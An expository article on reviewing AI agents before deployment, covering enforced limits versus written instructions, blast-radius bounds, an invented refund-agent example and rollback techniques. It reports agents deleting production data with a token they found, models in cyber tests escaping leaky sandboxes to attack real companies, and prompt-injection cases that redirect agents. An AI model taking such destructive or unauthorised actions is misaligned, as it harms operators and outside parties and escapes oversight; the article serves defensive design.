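# Design Review of Autonomous AI Agents: Stop Mechanisms, Irreversible Actions and Credential Scope

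## What a design review of an AI agent is

A design review of an AI agent is a structured check of the agent's design and live configuration against stated questions. An organisation does one before giving the agent real access to its systems, and again when the agent changes. An agent here means an AI model connected to tools so that it can take actions with limited human involvement, rather than only produce text. The reviewers examine what the agent could do if it were mistaken or manipulated, and what would stop it. They record any gaps, and a named person then decides whether the agent may run and with how much access.

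An incident in April 2026 raises nearly all the questions that reviewers ask in a design review, and both the customer and the hosting company have published accounts of it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live data its customers were using, as Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. By Crane's account, nobody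 had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

The agent needed a key to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. The key was a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands to a service. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's API accepted it for every operation, including deletion. The agent sent a single request, and the volume disappeared along with every backup that PocketOS could see. Crane says this took nine seconds. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

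Railway later recovered the data, and Crane posted the news on April 27, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Accounts differ on how much was recovered and how quickly. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, but Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer recovered everything. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* credits Railway's chief executive with helping to restore the data within an hour. That hour can only count from when he stepped in, since Crane still had no answer after 30 hours. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so what the agent did before it reached Railway's API is known largely from Crane's account.

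Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's scope could have been narrower. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, which made every token a master key. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project and one environment, and that this one had the widest scope available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. His list of options also partly supports Crane's account, because nothing on it except a login route meant for third-party apps limits a token to particular operations, such as managing domains, and Crane believed his token had that limit.

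Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, wrote that the backups were stored in the same volume as the data and were deleted with it. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further disaster backups at another site. The recovery showed that the data had survived, but a customer could hardly have counted on that. When someone else lost a volume on April 13, a Railway employee answered in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. Anyone reviewing PocketOS's arrangements that month would have had to treat deletion through the API as final. Railway has since changed API deletions to soft deletes, which the customer can undo for 48 hours before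 they take effect.

To a reviewer, an agent has any token stored in a file it can open, whether or not anyone meant it to. When some readers blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," as Information Age reported in *Gone in 9 seconds*. That is probably a fair description of what happened, but it makes little difference to a design review.

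### Written instructions and enforced limits

Cursor was the harness in this case, the software that connects a model to its instructions, its tools and the environment where its commands run. A tool is any function the harness lets the model call, such as searching files or, here, running a command on the developer's machine. A credential is whatever a service accepts as proof that a request may go ahead, such as a password, key or token. The definition of "agent" is less settled. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, offers only a working description in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*: a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

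PocketOS's agent had written rules. When Crane asked it afterwards why it had deleted the volume, its reply cited a rule against guessing and another against running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asks for them, and ended by saying it had violated every principle it had. Crane calls this a confession. The reply is better evidence of what the instructions contained than of why the agent acted, because the model generated the explanation after the deletion, and it may not match the process that led to it.

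Crane also doesn't mention that the second rule, read literally, did not cover the deletion. The rule refers to git, a program for keeping versions of source code, but the agent deleted the volume with a web request. A sensible person would have seen what the rule was for, and a model often will too, but a written instruction depends on the model interpreting it well every time.

An enforced limit is a restriction that software outside the model imposes, and it holds whatever the model decides. If Railway's API had accepted the token only for domain settings, it would have refused the deletion regardless of the agent's reasoning. The new 48-hour delay is also an enforced limit, because it applies to every caller. Crane likewise calls system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, "advisory, not enforcing". He adds that the usual advice to buy a better model would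 not have helped, because PocketOS was already paying for what he considered the most capable one on the market and had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, interviewed for ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, called the incident an access control failure. His company sells access control, but his diagnosis fits these facts.

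The distinction matters even more when somebody is trying to mislead the agent. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that redirects the agent because it takes the text as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a stranger's email whose hidden instructions lead an email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The system prompt can tell the agent to ignore such instructions, but that is also only text, and the agent may follow the attacker's text instead.

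OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and a file in the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. "Instructions alone are a weak defense," OpenAI writes. In the example, the repository's policies block the unsafe change, and the agent can propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but it can't put the change into effect. At PocketOS, according to both published accounts, nobody had injected anything and the agent made a mistake. But a token that could not delete volumes would have protected equally well against an error or an attack, so a reviewer can ask about both at once.

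Enforced limits can fail because they are software and have bugs. Crane cites a Cursor employee who acknowledged, in December 2025, a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent to read-only operations. Some controls outside the model are also only probabilistic. The Frontier Model Forum separates deterministic controls, such as a restriction on which network addresses the agent can reach, from probabilistic ones, such as a classifier trained to recognise injected instructions. A classifier lowers the attacker's success rate but does not bound what can happen, so it is not an enforced limit in the strict sense. The Forum also thinks that deterministic controls alone may limit the agent's usefulness too much, which seems right, and it recommends using both kinds. OpenAI says an advisory check should never be the only protection against effects that must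 never happen automatically. In practice, the reviewer asks which piece of software would block each consequential action and whether anyone has seen it do so.

### What a review takes in and what it produces

Reviewers start from the task, because permission to use a tool does not define the agent's job. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The vendor and amount may fall within the payment rules, so the payment would go through. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. Without a written statement of the task, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent should be making such a payment.

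Reviewers next map the data flows: what the agent reads, who can write to that material, and where the agent can send data. The tool inventory has to list individual actions, because searching tickets, changing records and administering the ticket system carry different risks even though they belong to the same service. For each credential, reviewers need to know what the service will let it do, which may be much more than its creator intended.

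The last input is the running configuration, which reviewers can use to check all the others. A diagram of PocketOS's systems based on what the staff believed would have shown a token for managing domains. Anyone who tried the token on a harmless request unrelated to domains would have found within a minute or two that it could do more than that.

A design review produces a set of findings and a decision. Each finding records a gap between the design and one of the review's criteria, with the evidence for it and a person responsible for closing it. The decision may be to let the agent run, to let it run with less access, or to hold it back until a particular gap is fixed. OpenAI asks for something similar from a threat model, which is a structured study of how a system could come to harm. OpenAI says the study should trace the path that data and authority take through the system, identify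 the credible ways to abuse it, and record what would call for a new review.

A design review adds to the testing and monitoring that most organisations deploying agents already do to some extent. Testing measures how often a model behaves in a given way across a set of prepared cases. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that the results of current evaluations can change considerably with small changes of wording and only partly capture real conditions, and that a model may behave differently while being evaluated. Even an accurate rate doesn't show what happens when the model gets it wrong. Crane quotes the first reply of Railway's chief executive to the news: "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." The evaluations that Abdelwahab describes cover Railway's own assistant, but the volume was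 deleted by a different agent, which called the API directly.

In a penetration test, people attack the running system with the owner's permission and report what worked. A successful attack proves that a hole exists more convincingly than any amount of reading can, but a failed attack reveals little about the routes nobody tried. Testers who think like intruders may also never consider an agent that wrecks a database while trying to help. A design review tries to list everything the agent has the authority to do, and testers can then use that list to choose what to attack.

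Runtime monitoring observes what the agent actually does. No review can replace it, but the speed of agents limits what it can prevent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that these systems can outpace human monitoring, and nine seconds is a good illustration. The review should therefore also cover whether anyone would notice a failure in time to do something about it.

The practice has two older roots. Aerospace and defence projects in the United States have long held a preliminary and then a critical design review, where people outside the design team examine the plans before anyone commits to building. The second root is threat modelling, from software security, in which engineers draw how data moves through a system, mark where it passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, and ask what an attacker could do at each point. Its best-known checklist is STRIDE,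 which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced at Microsoft in 1999 and which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. OpenAI still recommends STRIDE for agents, together with ATT&CK and ATLAS, two catalogues of attackers' techniques from the non-profit MITRE. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for accidents arising between components when each works as designed. PocketOS fits that description fairly well, because Railway's API handled a valid token as Railway had built it to.

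### The published criteria

Reviewers can draw their questions from four sets of non-binding guidance for agents that appeared between December 2025 and August 2026.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the most official document. The American agency CISA (2026) announced it on May 1 as the joint work of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). They wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry. It groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability, and recommends practices for each stage from design to operation. It is general advice, and the agencies call the relevant standards immature.

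OWASP, a non-profit community known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025. OWASP (2025) describes the list as a peer-reviewed framework produced by more than 100 experts for builders, defenders and decision-makers. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), links most of the ten risks to an actual incident or exploit. It illustrates identity and privilege abuse with leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope, which closely matches the PocketOS incident four months later. The list helps reviewers avoid overlooking a type of failure, but it ranks risks in general, so they still have to work out which ones a given agent is exposed to.

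The Frontier Model Forum dated its brief June 3, 2026, and calls it a preliminary overview. The brief is written for developers, deployers and users, and is useful to a reviewer mainly because it sorts the available controls by layer of the agent (model, surrounding system, harness, tools). OpenAI published its guide in August 2026 for chief information security officers and their teams. It is the most practical of the four, with a checklist at the end and definitions precise enough to apply.

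The agencies and OpenAI differ on how widely organisations should use agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler solution would do, including dropping the task. OpenAI describes how to widen an agent's use. An organisation starts with a clearly defined purpose, gathers evidence that the limits hold, passes what OpenAI calls an expansion gate, and moves on to more ambitious work. OpenAI sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in their wider use.

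A reviewer can allow for OpenAI's commercial interest and still use the guide. Its advice is more credible where it goes against that interest, as when it tells customers that instructions to its own kind of product are a weak defence. The agencies are less strict in the body of their guidance than in its introduction. They recommend phased deployment with gradually increasing access and autonomy, and they specify human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in such actions. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, makes a serious argument against simply refusing agents. He writes that a security team that says no gets shadow adoption, where employees connect agents without telling anyone and nobody collects data on them. Clinton is deputy security chief at Anthropic, which also sells agents, but the problem he describes is familiar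 from every kind of office software.

The two documents disagree mainly about which tasks count as low-risk, which a review can examine case by case. They largely agree on method. Both recommend narrow access, limits outside the model, approval gates before consequential actions, and wider access only after evidence supports it.

### An example: the refund agent

Suppose that an online shop has built an agent to deal with refund requests. The agent reads customers' support tickets, decides whether a refund is due, issues it through the shop's payment service and emails the customer. When many tickets arrive at once it can start up to four subagents, further agents that each carry out part of the work. The shop is invented, and so are its figures:

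| Feature of the refund agent | Figure |
|---|---|
| Largest single refund the payment service will accept | $500 |
| Refunds the payment service will accept | 10 a minute for each token |
| Subagents the agent can start | 4 |
| Interval at which a person checks on the agent | 30 minutes |
| Further time that person needs to stop it | 5 minutes |

This refund agent may be riskier than most people would assume. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an intruder uses a compromised component to move from a support agent that sorts tickets to neighbouring agents for billing and refunds, and ends up manipulating money. The refund agent also has access to private data (customers' records), exposure to untrusted content (whatever customers type into tickets), and the ability to communicate externally (by email). The Frontier Model Forum reports that some practitioners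 call this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The $500 ceiling and the rate of 10 refunds a minute are enforced limits, because the payment service rejects any request that exceeds them. The agent's instructions also tell it to refund only orders within the shop's return period, but the payment service doesn't check this. A customer with an old order could write in the ticket that a supervisor has waived the rule, and the agent might accept the claim. It might also misread a date. The review's first finding is that the return period exists only as a written instruction, and no software compares the order date with it before the refund is paid. The shop can close the finding by adding that check outside the model, then submitting a refund on an expired order to confirm that it is rejected.

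## Blast radius: how much harm one failure can do

No software checks the return period, so the refund agent can make a wrong payment. The harm depends on how many wrong payments it could make before anybody stepped in, and on what else it could do with the same access. Engineers call the extent of the damage from a single failure its blast radius.

### Three measures of reach and harm

OpenAI breaks blast radius into three measures. An agent's reachable surface is all the data, systems and actions it can access, and the destinations it can send things to. Its effective blast radius is the harm it can still do with the enforced limits in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. PocketOS's agent could delete a production volume because nobody else had to agree to it.

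OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customers' cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare a message to someone outside the company. If a person must approve each message before it goes out, the agent can only draft messages on its own. But by the time a person reviews the draft, the agent has already read the records. Their contents may already have gone to the company that hosts the model, and they could still leave by any other route open to the agent, such as the text of a web search. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what such an agent can read and what it can send.

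Attack surface, an older term than blast radius, means the places where an attacker can get in or exert influence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that every component of an agent, including its tools, data sources and memory, adds to the attack surface. But an agent with few ways in can still do serious damage. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

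Blast radius also doesn't measure how likely a failure is. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, separate the two by adapting a banking formula. A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money it would then lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee multiply the probability that an agent takes a harmful action, the severity of that action, and the blast radius. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and they call the paper preliminary and its numbers illustrative. The formula is still useful because each factor can be reduced in a different way. A better model should make harmful actions rarer, while a token with narrower permissions reduces the blast radius whichever model uses it.

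Expected cost, the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it would cause, can mislead a reviewer who looks at nothing else. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100, but a small shop might not survive losing $1 million.

### Tracing a path to each effect

To find an agent's blast radius, reviewers first list every effect the agent can have, including reading. OpenAI suggests asking which outcomes would be irreversible, costly or regulated, and which would be hard to detect afterwards. For each effect, reviewers then work back to any low-trust input that could lead the agent to produce it. A low-trust input is material that someone without the relevant authority can write, such as an incoming email, a web page or the response from an outside tool. Finally, they name the independent boundary that limits the effect if the agent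 is mistaken or manipulated, and treat it as a finding if they can't name one.

Serious harm can start with a minor component. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a company that gives its procurement approval agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. A reviewer who assessed that tool alone would probably have rated it harmless.

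OpenAI recommends putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A payment threshold belongs in the payment service, because a threshold in the harness doesn't apply to requests that reach the service by another route. Reviewers should then test the control with realistic prompt injections and check the affected system for the result. For a payment, they should check the payment service's own records, because an agent's report that it made no refund doesn't prove that none was made.

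A customer's ticket can influence everything the refund agent does. Each payment is capped at $500, but there is no limit on the total the agent can refund.

### Tools in combination

Tools that seem harmless separately may be dangerous together. OpenAI gives two examples. An agent that can both read sensitive data and send external messages could disclose that data. An agent with a shell, which runs commands on a computer, can bypass higher-level controls if the computer also has unrestricted network access. Even if the harness offers only a short list of approved tools, the agent can use the shell to write its own program and contact a service directly.

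An agent with 10 tools has 45 possible pairs of tools, and reviewers are unlikely to discuss them all. They can shorten the job by marking which tools bring in text that strangers can write, which read private data, and which have effects outside the organisation. They then need to check each tool that reads private data against each tool with an outside effect. This won't catch everything, because agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated and turn a minor error into a major one, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn. OpenAI wants tests of tool combinations to count as security tests in their own right.

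If the refund agent could open any customer's record and email any address, an attacker could write a ticket that got it to send them another customer's details. If the shop's email service accepted only the address on the order, the agent couldn't email strangers, but an attacker who had placed an order could still receive another customer's details in the reply. The shop would also need to let the agent open only the record of the customer who raised the ticket it is working on. With both limits, the agent could disclose a customer's record only to that customer.

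### A bound on the loss

For harm that comes in repeated, countable actions, reviewers can calculate an upper bound:

harm ≤ actions per minute × minutes to detect and stop × loss per action

The refund agent can make 10 refunds a minute of up to $500 each. If it goes wrong just after a person has checked on it, the next check comes 30 minutes later, and stopping the agent takes another 5. In those 35 minutes it could make 350 refunds, worth up to $175,000. This calculation uses the limits that the payment service enforces because a manipulated agent could make refunds larger than the typical one, which is probably well below $500. It also assumes a single token, and subagents with their own tokens would multiply the total.

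The shop could reduce any of the three factors. Checking every 15 minutes would cut the bound to $100,000. Lowering the ceiling to $100 would cut it to $35,000, but a person would then have to handle every larger refund. A daily cap on total refunds works better than either. If the payment service refuses refunds beyond $6,000 a day, the day's loss cannot exceed that amount, however slowly anyone reacts. The agent would reach the cap after 12 refunds of $500, in little more than a minute.

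The review's second finding is that the payment service limits the size and rate of refunds but not their total. To fix this, the shop adds the $6,000 daily cap, then submits test refunds to confirm that the service rejects any that would take the total past $6,000. The tester should repeat this with a second token, in case the cap applies to each token separately. The cap should also cover any 24-hour period. If it reset at midnight, a failure late in the evening could cost $12,000 by early morning.

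A thief with a stolen model-access key can also keep spending until somebody notices or the key reaches a limit. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that in March attackers stole a key for running public models and used a substantial amount of credits. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

The bound holds only if the check reveals the problem. Someone who looks at the refund agent every half hour may see only payments that seem ordinary. If customers discover that the agent accepts a story about a supervisor waiving the return period, bad refunds could continue for weeks. At $6,000 a day, unnoticed losses would reach $180,000 in 30 days, more than the agent could lose in 35 minutes without any cap. To catch slow harm, the shop needs a different check, such as comparing a sample of each week's refunds with the original orders.

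Some kinds of harm don't fit the calculation. Disclosing a confidential record once is enough to do the harm, so the rate is irrelevant, and nobody can put a sensible price on the disclosure in advance. The refund agent might send an email that promises a customer a replacement or admits that a product is dangerous, which could legally commit the shop even if the payment service processed nothing. Nagaraj and Lee represent harm as a vector, a list with a separate entry for each kind, and reviewers can likewise record money, disclosure and commitments separately.

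The calculation also covers only one agent at a time. Nagaraj and Lee argue that when many agents are built on the same foundation model (a general-purpose model), one fault can affect them all at once, and adding more agents of the same kind does not dilute the risk. A company with several agents on one model should therefore add up their bounds rather than assume that only one will fail on any given day.

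### Containment in layers

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes how to reduce the blast radius by nesting several limits. A process sandbox separates the agent's program from everything else running on the machine. File isolation determines which files the agent can open, and would have kept PocketOS's agent away from a token in an unrelated file. Network restrictions determine which addresses it can contact. Rate limits control how often it can call a service, and budget caps limit its total spending. The paper's outermost layer represents the organisation's own boundary on risk.

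With several layers, a gap in one need not expose everything. If the refund agent got past its network restrictions, the payment service would still enforce the cap. This works only if the layers can fail separately. If one configuration file sets the file, network and rate limits, one mistake in it can switch off all three. Reviewers also should not assume that the harness supplies a layer. According to OpenAI, a harness does not provide isolation by itself, because isolation depends on the environment where the harness runs.

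Every layer also blocks some useful work. A coding agent with no internet connection can't look up documentation or download a library. Once the refund agent reaches its daily cap, honest customers have to wait, and someone who wanted to harm the shop could use up the cap on purpose. Huang and Zhou call the goal "minimum viable containment", meaning the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its task. Finding it takes some trial and error, and a sandbox that is too tight can encourage the shadow adoption that Clinton describes. OpenAI recommends telling operators which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. The shop could follow this advice by sending refunds above the cap to a person, with the reason attached.

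### Believed and actual reach

All of these calculations depend on knowing what the agent can reach. In 2026 three AI companies turned out to be wrong about that.

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could attack computer systems by having them try to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The contractor Irregular supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, and its staff believed this. But a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

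One model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's production data. Another published a malicious software package that was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company the model had not targeted. A reviewer who relied on the prompt to determine what the models could reach would have missed all of this.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not start looking for such incidents until July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then went through 141,006 evaluation runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. The runs in the four incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.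 Anyone who uses a detection time such as 35 minutes in the loss bound should therefore have some evidence that people notice failures that quickly.

A fairly simple check would have revealed the problem. Anthropic says that validating every internet access path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal it sooner. The most basic check is to request an outside web page from inside the environment, since any reply proves that the environment is not isolated. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to tell models what they should not access. The old prompts described what models supposedly could not access. The new wording is still only an instruction, but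 it still applies if the environment is misconfigured.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It withdrew that judgement in September, having concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. Its pre-release testing had not revealed behaviour this severe. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Checking the environments for an internet connection would therefore have prevented harm that the testing did not predict.

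Meta had a similar problem in an environment run by the same contractor, Irregular. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). An unnamed source said that the model had also changed the company's internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). The extent of the harm is uncertain because Meta's statement was "very brief and vague" (Huo, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, 2026).

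Google's case became public in September. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that a Gemini model broke into three companies in May during an exercise run by Irregular. The fictional target had the same name as a real business, and the supposedly isolated environment was connected to the internet. Irregular told Google in late July, and Google confirmed the incident only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google says the model did no damage and stopped whenever it recognised that it was in a real company's systems, and its vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the model had "acted appropriately".

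Gemini stopped by its own decision, not because of an enforced limit. One of Anthropic's models also stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic's researchers reran it from different points in the same episode, it kept attacking in most of the reruns. That result can't show how often Gemini would stop, because it comes from a different company's model, but it is a good reason not to treat one fortunate outcome as an enforced limit.

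An Irregular spokesperson said the Google case came from the same problem that had affected the other companies, and that Irregular had since fixed all known issues on its side (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). A shared contractor can evidently cause the kind of common failure that Nagaraj and Lee expect from a shared model. Customers that depend on a contractor's isolation should test that isolation themselves.

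Knowing exactly what an agent can reach is not enough to limit the harm it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a test and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to influence real software maintainers, according to the news site ComplexDiscovery. The models did this without escaping their sandbox, which had allowed the connection from the start.

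Unlike in ordinary use, the companies had asked the models in these tests to attack something, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely to arise otherwise. But the refund agent's owners could be just as wrong about which addresses it can contact, even though nobody has told it to break into anything.

### Whether the worst case rules out every agent

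Someone could object that if reviewers always assume the worst, they will presumably reject every useful agent. An agent that can send email could libel somebody, and one that can write code could write malware.

The effective blast radius is the worst case after the enforced limits, and an agent's owners can change those limits. The daily cap cuts the refund agent's maximum loss from a bad half hour by more than 96 per cent, and it doesn't restrict the agent on an ordinary day as long as the shop's normal refunds stay below $6,000. Limits can also justify giving an agent more freedom. Huang and Zhou cite Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, which can offer a "full-auto" mode because a sandbox limits the damage. Without the sandbox, a cautious developer would want to approve each of the agent's commands.

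The objection is stronger when it concerns far-fetched effects, because a list of everything imaginable would never end. OpenAI defines the effective blast radius first as the harm still "possible" after controls, and on the next page as the "plausible" scope and severity of that harm. The second definition would save reviewers a lot of work, but judgements of plausibility depend on what people believe about the agent's reach. In a test environment that everyone thought was sealed, a software package running on strangers' computers would hardly have seemed plausible. It seems safer to drop an effect from the list only when somebody has tested the limit that blocks it. Reviewers can then use likelihood to prioritise the remaining effects.

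For a few effects, such as publishing every customer's record, the shop may find that no probability is low enough to accept. Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this in their model, where detection and other non-preventive controls cannot substitute for preventing irreversible harm. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the action, so it does not rule out an approval gate that holds the action until someone decides.

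## Irreversible actions and human approval

An approval gate takes up somebody's time, so reviewers usually save it for irreversible actions. Identifying these actions is harder than it sounds.

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, a few weeks before its premiere. The newspaper's sources said the agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The backup had also failed. The agent's role remains uncertain. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", but its programme director did not entirely rule out AI, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

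An AI agent reportedly deleted a full season of a Swedish TV show, but the raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work are gone, and the premiere has moved from November 22 to some time in 2027. The deletion could be called reversible if the release date didn't matter, but it couldn't be undone in time for the November premiere.

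### What counts as irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state within an acceptable time and at an acceptable cost. Reviewers therefore have to state a time limit, a cost limit, and whose situation must be restored. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) mentions a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The company can correct its records in a minute, but that doesn't help a passenger who has already missed the flight.

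The same action can be reversible in one system and irreversible in another. A law professor at the University of Chicago asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes, and Claude deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He recovered them from copies in Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. In another case, a coding agent deleted 48,218 of a developer's working files and also destroyed the copies in his version history, which was stored in the same repository. Git could still list thousands of the filenames but could not recover the contents, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*.

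People also use "reversible" for three remedies with different results. Undoing an effect restores the earlier state. Compensating for it offsets the original action with another, but the original stays on the record. Containing it stops the effect from spreading but doesn't repair what has already happened.

| Effect | Best available remedy | What the remedy leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted file with a backup on the same disk | Undo, if the backup survived | Possibly everything, because one command or disk fault can destroy both copies |
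| Sent email | Compensate with a correction | The recipient has read the original and may have acted on it |
| Refund | Compensate by asking for the money back | The customer may refuse or may have spent it |
| Signed contract | Compensate by cancelling or renegotiating | Fees, and a counterparty who may say no |
| Disclosed record | Contain by closing off further access | The recipient still knows what it said |
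| Public post | Contain by deleting it | Readers and copies |

Whether some actions can be reversed depends on the details. Changing a disclosed password makes the disclosure nearly harmless, but nobody can change a disclosed medical history. A wrong refund is fairly easy to tolerate because the shop loses a known amount of its own money. A promise made by email may cost less, but the shop can't withdraw it without the recipient's agreement.

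### How rollback techniques work and where they end

In a dry run, software lists the files or records a command would change, without changing them. A person or another program compares the list with the task, and the command runs only if they match. The list can be misleading. The agent that deleted the 48,218 files was clearing out a test environment with 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location. These junctions pointed to the developer's live files, but a list of their names would probably have looked harmless.

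Rehearsing a destructive action can also cause real damage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a test of whether a clean-up script would refuse to delete important directories. The check correctly identified the developer's home directory as dangerous to delete, but the test's clean-up step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. He recovered most of the data from other sources. It is safer to rehearse on a disposable copy, with a credential that can't access the original.

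A soft delete marks data as deleted and hides it, and a separate job erases it after a waiting period. Until then, anyone with the right access can restore the data by removing the mark. Railway's 48-hour delay works this way. The waiting period has to be longer than it takes people to notice a loss, so 48 hours won't help with records that staff open once a month. A soft delete also gives no protection if the agent's token can erase the hidden data early.

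Taking a snapshot before a change protects against overwriting as well as deletion. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. Before an agent carries out an action that the system classifies as destructive, such as overwriting a file or writing to a database, a component called Chronicle saves the state of whatever the action would affect. If someone later decides that the action was harmful, the system restores the saved state. The protection fails if the classifier doesn't recognise the action as destructive, or if the agent can reach the snapshots. Restoring an old snapshot may also erase good work done since.

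In a staged commit, the agent prepares its change somewhere it has no effect, such as a draft email or a copy of the database. A person or program checks the change, and a separate step then makes it live, using a credential the agent doesn't hold. Gmail's "undo send" is a simple version, which works by waiting up to 30 seconds before sending the message so that the user can still cancel it. Staging doesn't prevent harm from a change once it is committed. The commit step has to apply exactly the version that passed the check, because otherwise the agent could edit the draft after the check and the unchecked version would go live.

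For a process with several steps in different systems, engineers can write a compensating transaction for each step in advance. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then can't hire a car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight, working backwards through its record of completed steps. Each cancellation is a new transaction that can fail, and it may require an outside company's agreement.

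Under Fokou's principle of reversible execution, no action within the system's own domain is truly irreversible. He acknowledges that the principle does not extend beyond that domain, because a sent email, a published message or a request to an outside service may be impossible to reverse. He recommends requiring human approval before such actions. His main result, that the system blocked 98.9 per cent of 280 attacks in its default configuration, does not measure recovery.

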